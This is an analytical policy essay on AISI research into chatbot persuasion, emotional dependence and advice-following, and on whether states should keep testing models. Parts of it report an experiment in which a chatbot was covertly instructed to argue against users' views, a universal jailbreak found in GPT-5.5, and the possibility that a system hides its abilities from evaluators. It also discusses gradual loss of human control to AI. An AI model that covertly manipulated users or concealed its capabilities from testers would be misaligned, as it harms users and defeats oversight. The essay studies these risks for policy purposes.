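Most of the people who used chatbots for politics thought the answers were useful and accurate, but users can't easily judge accuracy. Luettgau and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,147 other people. Each person researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy), using either a chatbot or a search engine. Before and after their research, they rated their agreement with true and false statements about all four topics.

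People were slightly better informed after doing research, whichever tool they used. They agreed more with true statements and less with false ones, but the average changes were less than 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner.

The title's "as effectively" is a little too strong. On the paper's statistical scale, research improved people's ability to tell true statements from false ones by 0.26. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, but it could plausibly be between −0.09 and 0.13. This means chatbot users may have learned anything from about a third less than search users to about 50% more. The result is still good evidence against the fear that chatbots leave voters badly misinformed, at least when the chatbots aren't instructed to take sides.

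In a further experiment with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive made no clear difference to what they believed. This experiment measured persuasion differently from the *Science* study, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. Luettgau and colleagues had the chatbot argue for a randomly chosen side and then averaged beliefs across everyone, so movements in opposite directions could cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues, in the *Science* study, measured movement towards whichever side the chatbot supported.

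### From the experiment to the electorate

A rough calculation shows how much the effect could shrink outside the experiment. Suppose that every chatbot in Britain had argued for the same position in 2024, that the 13% of voters who asked about current affairs had moved by the experimental average, and that 40% of the effect had lasted until they voted:

0.13 × 9.4 × 0.40 ≈ 0.5 points

That is half a point on the 100-point scale, averaged over the electorate. The calculation probably overstates the effect in 2024, because chatbots did not all argue for one side and most users had not asked for a debate. Opinions about candidates may also be harder to change than opinions about policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an American study in which six minutes with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points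 towards her. But many more people use chatbots now than in 2024, and the estimate would grow in proportion.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) directly tested whether the persuasion seen in experiments carries over to everyday use. They built their own chatbot service and paid 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it for ordinary tasks, such as planning trips. After four weeks, the chatbot began to argue covertly against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It raised the subject only when it fit naturally into the conversation. Other users had an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

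| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |

Measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's opinions vary, one open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. The change of one percentage point in support was too small to distinguish from chance.

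Part of the reason is that the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of users had encountered the subject, so Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the service. Even then, 40% of users never encountered it.

Rarity does not explain everything, however. The covert instructions increased the share of people who heard the chatbot's argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on those who heard it only because of the instructions:

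0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument, and some of its effect had probably faded by the final survey. Both models were able to persuade people. In a separate test, one open conversation with either model moved opinions on basic income by more than half a standard deviation.

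Users of the covertly persuasive chatbot also rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that manipulated its users could therefore lose some of them, and stronger manipulation would be easier to spot.

The experiment is reassuring about a company that quietly tells its chatbot to favour a policy, but less so about political campaigns, which reportedly already use AI to exchange text messages with voters. A campaign's chatbot can start the conversation itself instead of waiting for someone to mention the economy. Many people would ignore it, but the few who replied would have conversations closer to those in the AISI experiments.

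### Who holds the missing data

AI companies hold the best evidence of how often people discuss politics with chatbots. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used the Anthropic Economic Index for April and May 2026 and found that politics was the main subject of about half a percent of American conversations with Claude, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. The share of conversations about politics rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May, compared with states that voted later.

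These figures depend heavily on what counts as political. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's own analysis of a week in September 2026, in which elections or voting came up in 0.51% of American conversations, while politics, public policy or social issues came up in 5.75%. About one conversation in 10,000 included a request for a voting recommendation. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined records of political conversations and found that searching for information, writing and working with documents accounted for 89.5% of what users asked for. Such requests, for example for help with a letter to the council, are different from a nine-minute argument about housing policy.

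Outsiders can study such records only on terms the company sets. In a pilot programme in 2026, Anthropic analysed about 250,000 Claude conversations each for researchers at Stanford and Oxford. Its legal and privacy teams reviewed the plans first, and the company paid for the analysis. Anthropic left out conversations from business customers and from companies that build their own products on Claude, so the data would not have included a campaign's chatbot. The campaign, or the firm that built the chatbot for it, would hold those records.

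Even complete records of conversations would not show whether chatbots persuaded users, because they do not include what users later believed or how they voted. Researchers would need to survey the same people about their opinions several times and, with their permission, link the answers to their chatbot histories. To establish cause, a company could randomly vary how its chatbot answers political questions and then survey users, as Velez and colleagues did on their own service. But this would be an experiment on voters, and few companies would want to be found running one before an election.

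AISI could monitor chatbots for covert persuasion without anyone's data. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can send it the same questions repeatedly and look for changes. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A weekly check might have caught this quickly, but it would be less likely to catch a chatbot that changed its answers only for certain users, such as undecided voters in marginal constituencies.

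## AISI's research on emotional dependence and reliance on AI advice

AISI's Human Influence team, which ran the persuasion experiments, also studies people who use chatbots for company, comfort or advice. Lawsuits over the deaths of young users have drawn attention to this use, but they cannot show how common harm is.

Debates about dependence often mix up three things that researchers measure in different ways:

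| | Example | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Someone talks to a chatbot after a bad day | Surveys and AI companies' records |
| Attachment | The same person is sad when the chatbot is unavailable | Ratings of feelings, and behaviour when access ends |
| Harmful dependence | The person keeps using it although it makes their life worse | Mental health and social life, compared with those of similar people who use it less or differently |

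People can use a chatbot every day without becoming attached to it, and attachment need not be harmful. Most people, for example, are attached enough to a close friend to be sad if that friend moved away. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies. The reviewers concluded that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or behavioural addiction.

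### How many people use AI for emotional support

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) includes a survey of 2,028 British adults. It found that 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the previous year, while 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The report's summary gives the first figure as "over a third", which is slightly too high.

The 33% figure uses a broad definition that covers companionship, emotional support and social interaction, so it could include both someone who once chatted with ChatGPT out of boredom and someone who confides in it every night. Among those who had used AI in this way, 68% had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used products designed for companionship.

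The respondents had signed up for AISI's month-long trial of conversations with a chatbot. AISI matched the sample to the census by age, gender and race, but it recruited participants through Prolific and paid them. People who dislike chatbots probably volunteer less often for such a study, so the true share among British adults may be lower.

Surveys that ask narrower questions find much lower rates. In a survey of 750 British people published by the Bennett School (2025) at Cambridge, nearly one in 20 said they relied on AI for emotional support, and one in 50 had chosen to spend time with an AI companion over a real person. Estimates of dependence should start from the 4% who use AI daily and the one in 20 who rely on it rather than from the 33%, though neither group is necessarily worse off.

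### When Character.AI stopped working

AISI also studied what users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, wrote on Reddit when the service failed. The app's forum has about 2.5 million members and normally gets around 33 posts an hour. During an outage in June 2025, the rate rose to roughly 1,000 an hour. In many posts, people described anxiety, depression, restlessness, lost sleep or neglected responsibilities. Some asked other users for support.

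Server outages happen at times unrelated to users' moods, so if people suddenly write differently during one, the loss of access is the likely reason. Software updates allow a similar inference. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) reports on a study in which some users grieved after an update changed their AI companion's personality.

The posts are much less useful for estimating how many people are attached. Even if a different person wrote each of the 1,000 posts in an hour, they would make up 0.04% of the forum's members. People also complain and joke online when a bank or a video game goes down, and AISI doesn't compare the posts with reactions to that kind of outage. AISI would learn more by regularly surveying a random sample of users, so that some answers came just before an outage and others during it, but it would need Character.AI's help to do this.

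### A month with a warm or cold chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that AISI and the University of Oxford ran to test whether a chatbot's manner causes users to become attached to it. The researchers varied how "relationship-seeking" the chatbot was. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences and shows a personal interest in the user.

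They controlled this with a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents a direction in the model's internal activity. If *h* is the activity at one layer of the model and *v* is the vector, the steered activity is:

h′ = h + λv

The multiplier λ sets how warm the chatbot is. At +1 it is at its warmest, at −1 it is cold and formal, and at 0 it behaves normally. The model was Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download. Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can get a chatbot to abandon them. In tests where a simulated user asked for a different style, chatbots with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25.

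The same 2,028 people entered the trial, and 1,820 of them completed it. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks in spring 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five doses, and either personal topics or debates about British policy. They also randomised whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

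| Outcome, on scales from 0 to 100 | Warm rather than cold chatbot | Personal rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging people found it | +7.4 | No clear difference |
| How helpful people found it | No clear difference | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |

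"Reliance" here means wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, using what it said, or acting on its advice. Part of the large difference between topics is to be expected, because a debate about housing policy gives people little to act on.

In the first session, people found warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than cold ones, but by the twentieth the lead had shrunk to four points, as people tired of the warm chatbots and grew to like the cold ones. Yet people with warm chatbots were on average six points sadder than those with cold ones when each week's conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. Psychologists who study addiction look for this pattern, in which people want something more while enjoying it less.

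Attachment and the desire for future companionship peaked at a warmth dose of about 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because a chatbot that claims to have had a childhood puts people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were warmer. The median 2025 model matched a dose of 0.28, already fairly close to the peak.

#### How strong is the evidence of dependence?

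Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their sadness at the end of each week grew while their enjoyment fell. That figure means little alone, because a quarter of people would show the same pattern if each score were equally likely to rise or fall by chance.

The comparison between groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern, an increase of about four percentage points. For people who used a warm chatbot and talked about personal matters, the increase was one in 11, or about nine points. The researchers used one-sided tests, which make it easier for a result in the expected direction to count as significant, so the smaller effect needs to be replicated.

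The trial also measured behaviour by letting participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% of the single-session group did so. The researchers did not assign people randomly to one session or a month, so some of that difference may have another cause.

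None of this shows harm. After a month, people who had used warm chatbots and people who had used cold ones had about equally good emotional and social health. People who had discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. But they were no worse off than the single-session group, so Kirk and colleagues suggest that these people had missed a benefit of talking about something else.

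An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If warm chatbots lowered the emotional health of 1% of users by one standard deviation, the average would fall by 0.01, well within the trial's margin of error of 0.05. The trial also paid people to keep talking, so it could not show whether anyone would have neglected work or friends to talk to a chatbot. The summary of *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a 2025 talk by AISI's Anna Gausen, describes "addiction-like patterns", which goes somewhat further than these results allow.

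### Advice that people follow

AISI's other large trial examined whether people follow advice from AI. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

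Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The first figure has attracted more attention, but the second is a reason not to read too much into it, since chatbots offer suggestions about almost anything and many people will say they tried one, even on a minor matter such as a knitting pattern. The paper's figures by topic are also a little lower, from 64.8% for careers to 73.0% for health, apparently because they cover a different set of participants. All of these figures are self-reported.

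Participants did not become noticeably more cautious as the stakes rose. More than 60% followed advice that an AI grader rated as high-stakes, and 62% followed advice about problems they considered very severe. Giving the model personal details raised the share following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. A commercial chatbot with a year of someone's conversations in its memory might have a larger effect.

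Following so much advice did not leave people better off than chatting about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, the advice group's well-being was 0.09 lower than the hobby group's on the study's combined scale, and by the follow-up the groups did not clearly differ. People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but this was also true in the hobby group. Perhaps people who are ready to change something are more likely both to take suggestions and to feel better.

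Between 6% and 8% of participants had noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at the follow-up. The rate was about the same in the comparison group, who had talked about their hobbies. Without that group, readers could easily have attributed the worsening to AI advice.

The trial can't show whether a chatbot's advice is better than a friend's advice or no advice, because every participant talked to a chatbot. It is also poor evidence that AI advice is generally safe, because the researchers used a filter that checked every message and replaced harmful ones before anyone saw them. On review, they judged 0.09% of the model's messages potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one.

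### What AI companies can see

AISI had to recruit volunteers, while AI companies already have millions of users. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 people, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers varied whether people typed or spoke, and what they talked about. Heavier daily users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and to socialise less with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so this does not show that heavy use made them lonely. AISI's trial avoids this problem when measuring the effects of warmth, because the researchers controlled how warm the chatbot was.

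OpenAI could also use software to search ordinary ChatGPT conversations for emotional content, which AISI could not have done without the company. Anthropic took this approach further in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort users' beliefs, values or actions. For example, some users asked Claude what to text a romantic partner, apparently sent its words unchanged, and came back for the next message.

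Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might have distorted a user's beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

A rate per conversation does not show how many people are at risk. If the risk were exactly one in 1,000 and the same in every conversation, someone who had 200 conversations a year would have about an 18% chance of at least one severe case:

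1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

Anthropic's researchers analysed single conversations to protect privacy, so these rates alone do not show whether the cases were spread across many users or came mostly from a few troubled ones. If they came mostly from a few, far fewer people would be affected, but each would be in much greater trouble.

The figures also depend on software that classified the conversations. A small error rate could inflate them, as with rare occupations in Anthropic's usage data. If one conversation in 1,000 were severe and the software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the rest, about half of the flagged cases would be false alarms.

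Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. They found some people who later regretted sending messages that Claude had written, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". They also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That trend comes from conversations on which users chose to give feedback, so it may reflect a change in who gives feedback.

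Company records and AISI's trials are most useful together. According to a University of Michigan article, Anthropic found that health, careers and relationships made up 65% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for personal advice. AISI chose the same three subjects for its trial, which suggests that the trial covered what people ask about in practice.

### Is an engaging but harmful chatbot misaligned?

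If a chatbot keeps people coming back but leaves them worse off, whether it is misaligned depends on whose intentions it is supposed to follow. This matters for the scenario in which alignment is easy, where engineers could fix an alignment failure without much help from the state.

There is a good case for calling it misaligned. Developers often train models on people's ratings of short exchanges. In AISI's trial, such ratings would have favoured warm chatbots by 11 points, although most of that advantage disappeared within a month. The steering vector that made the model warmer also made it more likely to flatter and agree with users. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Even an automated judge that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes rated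 the more disempowering reply higher. A developer that wanted to help its users would regard this as a fault in the training, and could try to correct it with ratings collected after weeks of use.

But a company that sells companionship by subscription may want users to feel sad when they leave. If so, its chatbot is doing what the developer intended, and aligning it more closely with the developer would make the problem worse. Users may not object either. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. It would be odd to call a chatbot misaligned for writing a difficult email that the user was glad to hand over.

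Flattery would probably do less harm in the easy world, so it is weaker evidence for monitoring there than job losses are. Two results from AISI's trial suggest that some dependence would remain. Reliance rose about three times as much with personal topics as with a warm manner, and a developer can't remove personal topics without making the chatbot useless to many people. The trial also showed that engineers can already make a chatbot more or less warm. A company that knows attachment peaks at a moderate level of warmth could use that knowledge to protect users from dependence or to keep them using its product.

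Developers in the easy world would still have to find out how their products affect people over months. Some would study this themselves, as OpenAI did, so the state could contribute most by testing products whose makers don't want to find out about those effects.

### What has happened since

AISI does not seem to have repeated or extended either trial. It had announced no new study of dependence on its blog by late October 2026. The posts labelled as the Human Influence team's between January and late October were about how the wording of a question affects models' flattery and whether chatbots admit to being AI when asked.

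The closest follow-up to AISI's trial is *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which Google DeepMind researchers had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some of the chatbots remembered earlier conversations or had information about the user from a survey. People's sense of closeness to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on this personal information. This finding agrees with AISI's trial, in which memory made little difference to most outcomes, and suggests that limiting what a chatbot remembers would do little to prevent attachment.

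It is hard to trace any rule or product change to AISI's findings. The urgent safeguard reforms that Kirk and colleagues mention came after the lawsuits but before their paper. Large AI companies had also already begun to let users choose between a friendly and a more professional tone. AISI's partnership with Microsoft, which covers conversations in sensitive contexts, may be the most likely way for its research to influence a product.

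A new rule would first need a regulator willing to propose it. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* called Britain's AI legal landscape "patchy and confused" and noted that no single body coordinates regulation. AISI can tell a medicines regulator, a media regulator or a consumer watchdog that moderately warm chatbots create the most attachment, but each could reasonably consider the problem another's responsibility.

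## Whether effects monitoring is the stronger reason for state expertise if alignment is easy

If alignment turns out to need only ordinary engineering, a government with a few dozen AI specialists would have to decide whether they should keep testing models or spend more time studying how AI affects people and firms. The choice depends on how much the state's work adds to what others would do anyway, and on how much of that work needs people who understand AI models. The case for monitoring is stronger on what the state would add than on the need for AI specialists.

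### What developers would leave undone

Most of the harms that monitoring covers, such as lost jobs and dependence on chatbots, can happen without a misaligned model. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute job losses and growing inequality to "people and organizations using AI to advance their own interests". A better aligned system would serve those interests more reliably.

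Developers have good commercial reasons to test for alignment. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files, the developer may lose the customer, and if alignment is easy, it could fix the fault at a reasonable cost. But customers don't choose an AI system because its developer has tracked whether other firms are hiring fewer trainees. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) argues more generally that organisations building AI are unlikely to bear the harm it causes to society. Easy alignment would therefore make some of the state's own tests less necessary, but it wouldn't fill the gaps in measuring AI's economic and social effects.

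Developers measure some of these effects, but each company has data only on its own users and can stop publishing when it likes. A state can survey firms that use no AI, and it can link people's degrees to their later earnings. Private records can be available sooner, though, as ADP's payroll data were.

Slow harms also need repeated measurement. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a proposal for evaluating advanced AI, calls continuous monitoring after release "uniquely capable" of observing harms that build up over time, including dependency and the loss of skills. It recommends separate baselines for different age groups, because longer sessions may be healthy in adults but a sign of dependence in adolescents. But the proposal would allow nonprofits, auditing firms or public bodies to do the monitoring, as long as they did not depend on developers for money. This is a good argument for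 independent monitoring, but it does not show that the state has to do it.

### Testing by permission

A government can survey employers or study payroll records without an AI developer's consent, but it needs that consent to test a model before release, and a developer can easily withhold it. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to give AISI the model for testing beforehand, although it had given access to similar American organisations. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had been absent from Anthropic's pre-release tests. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, describes British fears that only the US government would review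 the most advanced models.

The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. But later that month the White House asked both companies to let US officials check new models before AISI did, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

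Britain got this reversed in October. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said anyone relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

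Even with access, AISI may not be able to complete an evaluation. In spring 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and needed only six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting around the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that AISI cannot require changes to a model or block its release. Nobody is required to tell Parliament if a developer refuses access.

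The episode supports monitoring less strongly than it first appears to. A law could require developers to submit their models, although Britain would struggle to enforce it against American companies that the White House supports. Monitoring that relies on usage data also needs AI companies' permission, and they hold much of the best evidence about persuasion and dependence. A state is independent of developers only when it uses surveys, its own records, or experiments on models that anyone can download.

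### Misuse of aligned models

A criminal and a security consultant might both ask an AI agent to find the weak points in a hospital's computer network. An agent that does what its users intend can help either of them, and it may have no way to tell which one it is working for.

Easy alignment would make only part of model testing redundant. Testers would have less need to check whether a model deceives its users or pursues goals of its own. But they would still have to find out how much it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards worked.

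These abilities are growing quickly. AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to less than five months, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The difference is large over a year:

Doubling every eight months: 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times as long

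Doubling every five months: 2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3 times as long

Criminals can also use a new AI capability sooner than most companies can. Kapoor and Narayanan stress this difference in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They expect AI to affect jobs slowly because firms have to reorganise their work around it, but they acknowledge that an attacker can skip that step.

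Supporters of monitoring can answer that official tests miss many of the models criminals use. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, point out that some developers release models without safeguards, and that small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from others. Bernardi and colleagues also expect falling costs to let more developers build powerful models. Training GPT-3 required at least $4.6 million worth of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

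But testing the leading models is useful even if criminals never use them, because the tests show what other models will soon be able to do. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. A hospital could use those months to repair its network if someone told it what to expect. Misuse is therefore a good reason to keep testing even if alignment is easy, so the case for monitoring can't depend on testing being pointless.

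### How would a government know that alignment was easy?

In a letter to Andy Burnham dated 29 November 2026, AISI wrote that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI also believed, though it was highly uncertain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, partly because AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models.

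AISI is not neutral, because it benefits when ministers think testing is important. But some people at AI companies are just as worried. AJ Bell reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

A government that stopped testing because it assumed alignment was easy would lose one of its few ways of finding out it was wrong. Effects monitoring would be a poor substitute, because if alignment is hard but looks easy at first, as Anthropic warned in 2023, employment and adoption figures could seem normal while the danger grew.

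Someone who favours monitoring could reply that this objection changes the question, because a government that already knew alignment was easy would not need tests to find out. That is logically correct, but the government's knowledge would probably come largely from tests. Developers would also have to keep confirming it, because methods that work on one generation of models may fail on the next. Even a long run of good results would not be conclusive, since a system that can conceal its abilities from evaluators could pass, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out.

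In practice, a state would be acting on a guess that alignment is easy. It could reasonably move some staff to monitoring as evidence for that guess improved, but closing its testing programme would be reckless.

### Results that arrive late

Monitoring can find an effect only after it has begun, and official records take months to arrive. If results appear a year after the events they describe, and the length of tasks AI can do doubles every five months, the latest models by then can handle tasks about five times as long as the models studied could.

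The delay matters less for jobs than this suggests, because employment changes more slowly than AI models do. In *AI as Normal Technology* and their later essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new ability affects the economy only after companies have built products around it, reorganised their work and dealt with regulation. If employers take three years to automate most junior accounting jobs, a study published a year late can still help people training during the remaining two years.

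This reply weakens when adoption speeds up, as it has among large American firms. It also fails for sudden harms. If AI agents caused a bank run, or a campaign's chatbots swayed undecided voters in the week before an election, monitoring would mostly help people understand afterwards what had happened. Faster instruments, such as the survey the Census Bureau runs every two weeks or AISI's count of tools that can make payments, reduce the delay but provide less information about the harm itself.

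Testing just before public release can also come too late. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers first use their most capable models inside their own companies, without external oversight. By the time it is tested, a model may have spent months writing software or helping to build its successor.

### Does monitoring need AI specialists?

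Economists and statisticians did most of the American work on AI and jobs. They did not need to know how a language model works to compare the payrolls of young and old programmers or to ask businesses whether they use AI. This is a serious problem for the argument that monitoring justifies technical AI expertise, because monitoring may be an excellent reason to fund a statistics office but only a modest reason to keep people who can train and test models.

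Some of the monitoring, including AISI's count of agents' tools and its trial of warm and cold chatbots, did depend on AI specialists. Checking the usage data that companies supply also takes technical skill. Specialists can also tell a statistics office when its survey questions are out of date, for example because users have moved from chatting with AI to delegating whole projects to it.

These tasks are important but probably need only a small team. Universities could do some of them, as Oxford did in the chatbot trial. Testing a new model, by contrast, requires technical staff throughout, and again a few months later when the next model appears.

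Narayanan and Kapoor list greater technical expertise in government among the policies that would help whatever happens with AI. They present it as preparation for both technical defences and policymaking, which seems right. Specialists hired to test models can spend part of their time on monitoring. AISI started with testing and took up monitoring later, and without its testing programme Britain might not have had anyone in government able to study persuasion or agents' tools.

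### Findings that nobody uses

A company can fix a flaw in its model's safeguards by itself, but a government that finds firms have stopped hiring trainees may need new spending, a new law and the cooperation of several departments to respond. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments have neglected resilience, which they define as the ability of a system to withstand and adapt to harm, partly because it requires this kind of cooperation between many bodies. They think the American federal government has a poor record of it.

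Bernardi and colleagues divide responses to harmful uses of AI into avoidance, which makes a harmful use less likely; defence, which makes that use less likely to cause harm; and remedy, which limits the damage afterwards. Applied to jobs, avoidance might mean making it cheaper to employ trainees, defence might mean retraining people while they still have work, and remedy might mean paying those who lose it. Bernardi and colleagues note that enough compensation could even leave people who lose their jobs to AI financially better off.

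Monitoring could help a government choose between these policies. If the main problem is reduced hiring, redundancy payments will miss most of the people affected, but a subsidy for first jobs would reach them. Still, nobody knows how well many of these policies would work, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus lists the tools governments can use as a subject for further research.

This is currently the strongest objection to the case. Britain has indicators but no thresholds that would trigger action, and Congress has passed none of the bills on measuring AI's effects on jobs, let alone a response to those effects. Supporters can fairly reply that governments should fix their policies rather than give up on measurement. But until they do, a better estimate of how many jobs AI has displaced may change very little.

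### Three views of slow social harm

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, and that people will remain in control of it. They treat deception by AI models as an engineering problem that developers must address during development and deployment, which is close to assuming that alignment is easy. If AI is normal in this sense, they write, social and economic risks "become far more important than the catastrophic ones". They think the social and economic risks are extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, and they call for monitoring of how people use AI and what goes wrong.

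Bernardi and colleagues do not assume that AI is normal, and the threats they consider include a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. They want societies to put more effort into adaptation, which means reducing the harm from a given AI ability once it has spread to a given extent. They compare this with climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and build flood defences, and cite an estimate that adaptation received 27% of climate finance. They describe adaptation as a complement to controlling AI's abilities, so they would have little reason to shut down model testing.

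Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) present the most alarming view of slow harm in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to keep them running. In the United States, for example, about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for more than a century, so firms make what those workers want to buy. A government that relies on taxes from wages also has a reason to keep its citizens productive and reasonably content.

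If AI took over most work, this dependence would disappear. A state that raised its money from AI companies' profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and threatening to strike would give unions little power. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could permanently lose influence, and perhaps even go extinct, without any AI system seizing power. They write that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient" to prevent this.

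On this view, monitoring addresses a possible catastrophe even if alignment is easy. But the usual statistics might not reveal it. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which GDP grows rapidly while people control a shrinking part of it. They call for attempts to estimate how disempowered people have become. A statistics office could start with the share of national income paid to workers and the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, both of which governments can already estimate.

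*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technical progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. That assumption is questionable, because voters losing their incomes might demand limits on AI long before they lost their influence. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies which profit from replacing people could use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. Today's data can't settle the matter, because AI's measured effects on employment are still small.

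Few writers, if any, seem to rank effects monitoring directly against model testing. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest, but they rank risks rather than these two kinds of work. Studying the bigger risk is not always the better use of specialists, because their work also has to reveal the harm in time, add something new and lead to action.

### A calculation with invented numbers

One way to combine these considerations is to multiply them:

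Value = harm at stake × chance of detecting it in time × additionality × chance of useful action

Additionality here means the share of the result that would be lost if the state had no AI specialists. The numbers below are invented and describe a government that is certain alignment is easy. Harm is in arbitrary units.

| | Effects monitoring | Model testing |
|---|---|---|
| Harm at stake | 100 | 50 |
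| Chance of detecting it in time | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Additionality of state specialists | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Chance of useful action | 0.4 | 0.5 |
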